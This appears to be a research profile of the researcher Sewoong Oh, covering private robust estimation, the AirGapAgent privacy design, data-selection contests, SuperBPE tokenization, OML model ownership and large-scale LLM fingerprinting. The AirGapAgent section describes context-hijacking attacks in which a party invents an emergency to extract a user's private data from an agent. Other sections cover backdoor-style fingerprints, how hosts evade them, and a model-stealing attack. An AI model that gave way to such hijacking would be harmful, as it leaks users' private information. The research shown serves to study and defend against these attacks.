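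This filter is hard to make private because changing one person's data can change which points it deletes, and how many. Liu and colleagues' algorithm, PRIME, therefore keeps the list of deleted points secret and works with noisy summaries of the remaining data, such as its mean. Each round adds to the total privacy loss, and the standard filter may need about d rounds for data with d dimensions. PRIME checks many directions at once, which reduces the number of rounds to the order of (log d)².

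Liu and colleagues also designed a second algorithm, which needs far less data but takes a time that grows exponentially with d. For data without heavy tails and with known covariance, the sample sizes are as follows, leaving out constants and some logarithms:

| | People needed for an error of about α | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| PRIME | d/α² + d^1.5 · log(1/δ)/(αε) | d³ + nd² for n people |
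| Second algorithm | d/α² + (d + √d · log(1/δ))/(αε) | exponential in d |
| Minimum for private estimation, even with honest data | d/α² + d/(αε) | |

With d = 10,000, α = 5 per cent, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the formulas give about 280 million people for PRIME and 4.2 million for both the second algorithm and the minimum. Because the formulas omit some factors, these numbers are poor estimates of what an actual study would need, but they show that, given unlimited computing time, a private estimate can be robust with almost no extra data. PRIME needs more people because it must find the directions of greatest variance privately, and the known methods for doing so require on the order of d^1.5 people. Liu and colleagues left open whether an efficient algorithm could avoid this requirement.

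Robustness can also reduce the amount of noise that privacy requires. The noise added to an answer to hide one person's data has to be as large as the change that person could cause. In a database of 1,000 incomes, replacing an ordinary earner with someone who makes $1 billion raises the average by about $1 million, and noise on that scale would make the answer useless. A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest 5 per cent of incomes before averaging. If the 900 incomes that remain run from $10,000 to $210,000, one person can change their average by only about $200,000/900, or $222.

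Liu, Kong and Oh (2021) built a general method called HPTR on this idea in *Differential privacy and robust statistics in high dimensions*. To estimate a mean, HPTR measures how far each candidate is from the trimmed mean in every direction, in units of the trimmed standard deviation, and uses the largest distance as the candidate's score. It then picks a candidate at random, giving much higher probabilities to those with better scores. One person's data can change these scores by only about 1/n, whereas it can change a score based on a high-dimensional robust estimate by √d/n or more.

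The $222 limit holds only when the middle incomes in a database are close together, but differential privacy must hold for every database. HPTR therefore first runs a private test of whether the data are regular enough for its noise level, and gives no answer if they fail the test.

For an error of η standard deviations, HPTR needs on the order of

d/η² + d/(εη)

people, up to logarithms, even when the covariance is unknown. This matches the best known lower bound. An earlier approach, which first estimated the covariance privately, had d² in place of d in both terms. The same method also covers regression, covariance estimation and principal component analysis, and tolerates corrupted data without any additional steps. Liu and colleagues designed it to find out how much data privacy requires, however, and it is too slow to use in high dimensions.

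Other researchers have since narrowed the gap between efficient and optimal algorithms. *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation* (2022) gave a general way to turn robust estimators into private ones. For Gaussian data, this led to polynomial-time algorithms that are private and robust and need close to the minimum amount of data. *A Fast Algorithm for Adaptive Private Mean Estimation* (2023) gave a polynomial-time algorithm for private mean estimation with unknown covariance that also needs close to the minimum amount of data, but it does not protect against corrupted data.

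### An assistant that sees only what it needs

Adding noise to personal data is little help when the recipient needs the exact value, as a restaurant does with a customer's phone number. At Google, Oh contributed to *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024), which presented a different kind of protection for AI agents that deal with other parties on a user's behalf. The paper appeared at CCS, a computer security conference. Eugene Bagdasarian and Ren Yi were the main contributors. Oh and his former student Peter Kairouz were among the eight authors.

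Bagdasarian and colleagues considered an agent that is booking a restaurant table and has access to everything in the user's profile. The agent should give the restaurant the user's phone number but not their medical history, which would be appropriate to share with a doctor. A dishonest restaurant can exploit this dependence on context by inventing a new context. In one example, the restaurant claims that aliens have invaded and will attack the Earth unless the agent reveals the user's age. The researchers called this context hijacking and compared it to phishing.

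AirGapAgent divides the work between two language models. Before any contact with the restaurant, the first model sees the user's task and full profile and selects the data the task requires. It never reads the restaurant's messages. The second model handles the conversation but has only the selected data, so the restaurant can't extract anything else by inventing an emergency. If the restaurant legitimately needs more, the agent asks the user.

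The tests used 20 invented people with 26 pieces of information each, and eight tasks, such as arranging a job interview or choosing a film. The main comparison covered the clearer cases, 20 pieces of information and six tasks, and ran on models of 2023 and early 2024:

| Model | Private data protected under attack, ordinary agent | Same, AirGapAgent | Necessary data shared without attack, ordinary agent | Same, AirGapAgent |
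|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra 1.0 | 45% | 97% | 99% | 89% |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | 38% | 92% | 74% | 66% |
| GPT-4 | 31% | 87% | 80% | 79% |
| Mistral Large | 35% | 91% | 87% | 83% |

Without an attack, the ordinary Gemini Ultra agent had protected 94 per cent of the private information. AirGapAgent's first model sometimes withholds something the task needs or lets through something private. The second model can also infer private information it was not given, since an e-mail address often reveals a name. In a test with all 26 pieces of information, all eight tasks and free-form answers instead of multiple choice, AirGapAgent protected 84 per cent under attack, compared with 31 per cent for the ordinary agent.

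The first model also needs a specific task. When it was given only the general area, such as "recommend" instead of "recommend a film for tonight", average protection fell from 97 to 69 per cent even without an attack. Gemini Ultra produced the labels for what was private, which people then checked, so its lead over the other models means little. All four models are long out of date, and newer ones may resist a story about aliens without this separation. The separation doesn't depend on a model's resistance, because a model can't reveal data it never received.

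### Institutes and awards

The Institute for Foundations of Machine Learning (IFML) partly funded SPECTRE. The US National Science Foundation set up IFML in 2020 as one of five new AI institutes. Adam Klivans and Alex Dimakis of the University of Texas at Austin led it, and the partners were the University of Washington, Wichita State University and Microsoft Research (Allen School, 2020). IFML (2020) described its goal as developing "entirely new classes of algorithms" for AI. According to Oh's CV, the grant was $20 million, of which $3.5 million went to Washington, and he was one of its senior personnel. The first term ended on 31 August 2025. Oh's homepage gives no information about what followed.

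He also joined AI-EDGE, a $20 million NSF institute on AI and communication networks that Ness Shroff of Ohio State University has led since October 2021. Oh's CV again lists him as senior personnel, while the AI Institutes' *People Directory Grid* lists him as part of the institute's leadership. The AI Institutes directory also lists him as a faculty researcher working on agents that detect threats at ACTION, an institute for AI agents in cybersecurity that Giovanni Vigna has led since 2023.

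In 2019 Oh, Fanti, Viswanath and others won the best paper award at MobiHoc, a conference on mobile networks, for a paper on blockchains. Google gave Oh and Fanti a joint research award of $80,000 in 2020 for work on generative models in federated learning, and gave Oh another $30,000 in 2022.

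## Language models, 2023 to 2026: training data, model ownership and public statements

Oh described his focus as "safe, responsible, and data-centric AI" on a staff page for a spring 2026 course at the University of Washington. Data-centric research tries to improve the data while keeping the model and the training method fixed. From 2023 on, Oh took part in several such projects, mostly in large teams. Over the same years, he also worked with a smaller group on how the owner of a language model can keep some control after giving copies away.

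### Contests in choosing data

When a new model outperforms an old one, the reason may be better data or better training, and companies rarely disclose enough for outsiders to tell which. Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) designed *DataComp*, a contest that isolates the effect of data. Entrants choose the training data, while the organisers fix the model, the training code, the amount of computation and the 38 tests. In one track, entrants select from 12.8 billion captioned images from the web. In a second, they can add data from elsewhere. The contest has four sizes, from 12.8 million to 12.8 billion training examples, so that groups with little money can enter.

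The model is CLIP, which learns to match images with captions and can then classify a picture by finding the label that fits it best. The organisers' best selection kept 1.4 billion images, about 11 per cent of the pool. A CLIP model trained on it correctly classified 79.2 per cent of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test. OpenAI's original model of the same size, trained with the same amount of computation, had reached 75.5 per cent.

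Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) did the same for text in *DataComp-LM*. Their pool holds 240 trillion tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. The training recipes for models of 412 million to 7 billion parameters are again fixed, as are the 53 tests. Entrants filter the pool or mix it with other sources.

Li and colleagues' best filter was a small classifier trained to distinguish ordinary web pages from two kinds of good examples, instructions with model answers and popular explanations from a Reddit forum. They kept the 10 per cent of pages that most resembled the good examples. This beat more elaborate filters, including one that used a language model to judge each page. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the result scored 64 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. That was 6.6 percentage points higher than the best earlier model with public training data.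 Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66 per cent but took 6.6 times as much computation to train.

A classifier trained on questions and answers may favour pages that help with exams, so the gain could be smaller for other uses. Oh was one of 34 authors on *DataComp* and one of 59 on *DataComp-LM*, and he led neither.

### Tokens longer than a word

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens before a language model processes it. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in a sample of text into a new token, until the vocabulary is full. In English, it soon merges "t" and "h" into "th", and then "th" and "e" into "the". Standard BPE tokenizers don't merge across spaces, so no token is longer than a word.

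*SuperBPE* (2025), led by Alisa Liu and Jonathan Hayase, relaxed this rule. Oh was one of its six authors. The tokenizer learns in two stages. In the version that gave the best model, it learns the first 180,000 tokens of a 200,000-token vocabulary in the usual way, then drops the rule about spaces to learn the last 20,000, which can be phrases such as "by the way".

A model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token, so encoding a text in fewer tokens reduces the computation needed to process it. SuperBPE used up to 33 per cent fewer tokens than BPE, depending on when its second stage began. Liu and colleagues also trained two 8-billion-parameter models that differed only in their tokenizer, using the same vocabulary size and amount of computation. The SuperBPE model scored 4.0 percentage points higher on average over 30 tests, including 8.2 points higher on MMLU, and needed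 27 per cent less computation to run. Because its tokens are longer, it was also trained on more text with the same computation, which may explain part of its lead. Oh's homepage links to the code and two trained models, with 8 and 11 billion parameters.

Longer tokens worsen a known problem with prompts that end partway through a token. If a prompt ends with "by the", a model that has learned "by the way" as one token has rarely been trained on the shorter pieces followed by "way", and may continue the text badly. Hayase, Liu and colleagues, again including Oh, addressed this in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) by computing the model's predictions byte by byte, so that it no longer matters where the prompt stops.

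### Open weights with a lock

A company that has trained a language model can keep it on its own servers and sell access, or publish the weights, the numbers that make up the model. If it sells access, users have to send it their data, and it can change the model at any time. If it publishes the weights, anyone can run the model privately, but the company cannot charge for use or prevent misuse.

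*Reclaiming "Open AI"* (Cheng, Contente et al., 2024) proposed a third arrangement called OML, for open-access, monetizable and loyal. Its 12 authors, listed alphabetically, include Oh, his students Hayase and Anshul Nasery, and Pramod Viswanath, who worked with him on privacy at Illinois. Users can download an open-access model and run it themselves. The owner of a monetizable model can charge for each use. A loyal model works properly only if its owner has approved the use beforehand.

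In the ideal version, a user who wants to submit a query x first computes h(x), a short code or a set of features derived from it, and sends that to the owner. The owner combines it with a secret key k and returns a permission

p = σ(h(x), k).

The user then gives the model both x and p. The answer must be close to the original model's if the permission is valid, and useless if the permission is forged or was issued for another query. The check should add little to the running time.

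Security is the hard part because the user has the whole file and can inspect or change any number in it. Cheng and colleagues therefore require that an attacker who has full access to the model and valid permissions for many queries they choose still can't build a copy that works without permissions. They prove that perfect security is impossible, so the practical goal is to make an attack prohibitively expensive.

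No existing method does all this efficiently for a large model. Special processors can keep the weights hidden from the person running them, but users then need those processors. Computing on encrypted data needs no special hardware but is far too slow. OML 1.0, the version Cheng and colleagues designed for use now, relies on detection and collateral instead of prevention. The owner trains secret questions and answers, called fingerprints, into the model. A company that wants to host the model puts down collateral and agrees to request permission for every query. Inspectors then pose as customers and ask the secret questions. If the host's service gives a secret answer and the owner has no record of a permission request, the host loses its collateral.

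This can make the model monetizable but not loyal, because the paper defines loyalty as approval before use and classifies OML 1.0 as enforcement after the fact.

### The link to Sentient

The proposal came out of Sentient, a venture that combines AI with blockchain technology. Its first version, *OML: Open, Monetizable, and Loyal AI*, was a white paper of more than 50 pages that referred to "our mission" at Sentient. It described a "Sentient Protocol" with layers for storage, distribution, access and incentives, and a blockchain to record who had contributed to a model and who should be paid. It also required that no single party control access.

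The revised version is a position paper that adds formal definitions and security requirements, compares several ways of building an OML model, and invites other researchers to work on the idea. Its definitions centre on one owner with one secret key. Community ownership remains the broader aim, and a group could hold the key jointly, but the mechanism works just as well for an ordinary company. The paper also changes "open" to "open-access", which is more accurate because users need the owner's approval even to fine-tune their own copy.

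The revised paper lists Oh only under the University of Washington. It lists Viswanath under both Princeton and the Sentient Foundation, and Himanshu Tyagi and Sandeep Nailwal under the foundation alone. Oh's homepage does not mention Sentient. He co-wrote the venture's founding technical document and later papers with its staff, but neither source lists a post for him there, now or earlier. Neither shows whether he has ever advised Sentient or whether the collaboration continues.

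### Why a model needs thousands of fingerprints

A fingerprint is a harmless backdoor whose trigger is the secret question. Earlier methods could embed perhaps a few hundred fingerprints in a model before it got worse. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, with Oh as last author, argued in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) that owners need far more.

An owner needs many fingerprints partly because each check uses some up. A host that sees a suspicious question can block it, so the owner shouldn't ask it twice. An unrelated model may also give the secret answer by chance, so the owner needs several matches before accusing anyone. If the chance is 3 per cent for each question, five out of five will match by accident about once in 41 million tries. At five questions a day, 100 fingerprints last less than three weeks.

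Hosts whose copies have different fingerprints can also cooperate, putting every question to all their copies and refusing to answer when the copies disagree. Nasery and colleagues' defence is to put each fingerprint into each copy at random. If the probability is one half, about one fingerprint in eight is in all three copies of a three-member coalition, and comparing answers does not expose it. With ten members, the share falls to one in 1,024. A pool of 24,576 fingerprints would then leave 24 on average. An honest host's copy would contain all 24 with a probability of only about one in 17 million, so the owner can still tell who cheated. A pool of 100 would probably leave no shared fingerprints for the owner to check.

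The choice of answer determines how many fingerprints a model can hold. A bizarre answer is easy to recognise, but the model has to change a lot to learn it, and thousands of such changes damage it. The most likely answer needs no change, but it doesn't prove ownership because other models give it too. Perinucleus sampling, which Nasery and colleagues introduced, chooses an answer between these extremes. It ranks the possible next words by probability and sets aside the nucleus, the top group that together accounts for, say, 80 per cent of the probability. It then picks the secret answer at random from the few words just below that group.

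Suppose a model is asked what to drink with breakfast and assigns a probability of 50 per cent to coffee, 25 to tea, 10 to juice, 4 to milk, 3 to water and 2 to cocoa. Coffee, tea and juice form the nucleus. The method picks one of the other three, such as cocoa, and trains the model to give that answer to that exact question. Nasery and colleagues also mixed ordinary text into the training and penalised large changes to the weights.

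They embedded 24,576 fingerprints in Llama 3.1 8B, about a hundred times as many as earlier methods allowed, and reported no loss of performance on standard tests. The fingerprints also persisted when they trained the model further on ordinary instruction data. An honest customer might do the same training, so this result doesn't show whether the fingerprints would survive deliberate evasion. A later paper from Oh's group, *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025), found that hosts who try to evade existing fingerprints can often do so with little loss of quality.

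### Loyal to whom?

In *Training AI to be Loyal* (2025), Oh, Tyagi and Viswanath gave the idea a political purpose, which was to make AI loyal to the community that builds it. In their view, this requires community ownership, alignment and control. Ownership means that people can use the model only with the community's approval and that members share the income. Alignment means that the model's values match the members' consensus. Control means that the model performs the functions the members have designed. Oh and his coauthors also want anyone to be able to join without permission, which requires an open model, and they propose OML as the way to reconcile openness with ownership.

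Control over open weights depends on who has them. A large company that sells access to the model has a deposit to lose, and inspectors can test its model because it answers queries from the public. OML 1.0 gives such a company a reason to pay. But inspectors can't query a model that someone runs privately at home, and someone with a leaked copy never paid a deposit. Fingerprints don't help against either of these users, who are the most likely to use a model for something its owner forbids.

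A working version of the ideal protocol would close that gap, but it couldn't offer both full privacy for the user and screening of queries by the owner. If h(x) is a code that hides the query, the owner can count and charge for queries but can't tell whether one asks for a recipe or a nerve agent. To refuse the second, the owner has to learn something about its content, and the user then gives up part of the privacy that made a local model attractive. The model itself could refuse harmful queries without reducing that privacy, but the safety would then come from its training rather than from the owner's permission.

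A loyal model could be unsafe even under perfect control. A model owned by a group of fraudsters, aligned with their values and performing the functions they designed, would meet all three conditions for loyalty. Safety also concerns people outside the community, who have no vote. Open membership adds another risk, because anyone who creates enough accounts or buys enough votes could change the consensus.

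The argument in favour is mainly an objection to closed companies, which the first OML paper said settle questions of safety according to their business and political priorities. A broad community might well weigh outsiders' interests better than a single firm does. But fingerprints or secret keys can't establish this claim about how communities govern themselves, and Sentient had a commercial interest in the answer.

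### What remains after the names are gone

Oh's earlier work on privacy dealt largely with numbers, where one can calculate how much noise to add. With text, people usually delete names, addresses and other identifiers, or have a model write synthetic records to replace the real ones. Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) tested such methods in *A False Sense of Privacy*. Oh and Pang Wei Koh, who jointly advise doctoral student Rui Xin, are coauthors.

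Standard evaluations count the explicit identifiers left in cleaned records. Xin and colleagues instead imagined an attacker who already knows a few harmless facts about someone, such as their routine social activities. The attacker finds the cleaned record that best fits those facts and reads the rest of it. For example, a medical note without a name may still mention that the patient sings in a choir and recently moved from Ohio. A neighbour who knows both facts can find the note and learn about the patient's history of drug use.

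By this test, a commercial Microsoft Azure tool for removing personal identifiers failed to protect 74 per cent of the information in MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions that describe patients. Differential privacy reduced the risk to some extent but made the text much less useful. MedQA's exam cases are dense with clinical detail, so the figure may not hold for a typical hospital's files. It also depends on how much the attacker already knows. The result is still a serious objection to the common assumption that text without names is anonymous.

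### Public statements and present position

Oh has said little in public about AI beyond his research. *Mitigating security, privacy and safety risks of emerging technologies* (White, 2026), published in October 2026, is a question-and-answer session with him and Franziska Roesner, who co-directs the Allen School's security and privacy laboratory. It belongs to a series on "grand challenges" in computing. The programme behind the interview, the Allen School's *Grand Challenge 6*, covers how to anticipate security, privacy and safety problems as technology spreads. The school's position, which is not specific to Oh, is that these problems are a matter for design, law and policy as well as engineering.

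The broadest views published under Oh's name are in his papers with Sentient. In one, Cheng and 11 co-authors, including Oh, warn that a handful of powerful organisations largely determine the course of AI through "unaccountable decisions", and call for more people to help build it and share in the income. Searches under his name found no statement on catastrophic AI risk or on regulation, though he may have made one elsewhere. He was not among the five Washington researchers whom UW News asked about AI risk in its September *Q&A* (2026).

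Oh is now the Paul G. Allen Career Development Professor at Washington. According to his homepage, two of his doctoral students, Hayase and Thao Nguyen, graduated in 2026. Nguyen, whom he co-advised with Ludwig Schmidt and who had worked on *DataComp*, went to the AI company Anthropic. The homepage lists both Anthropic and an assistant professorship at the University of Texas at Austin for Hayase, without dates. In 2024, Hayase shared a best paper award at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, for work done during an internship at Google. That paper, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used an SVD to recover the final layer of commercial models from their outputs, which works because those outputs form a low-rank matrix.
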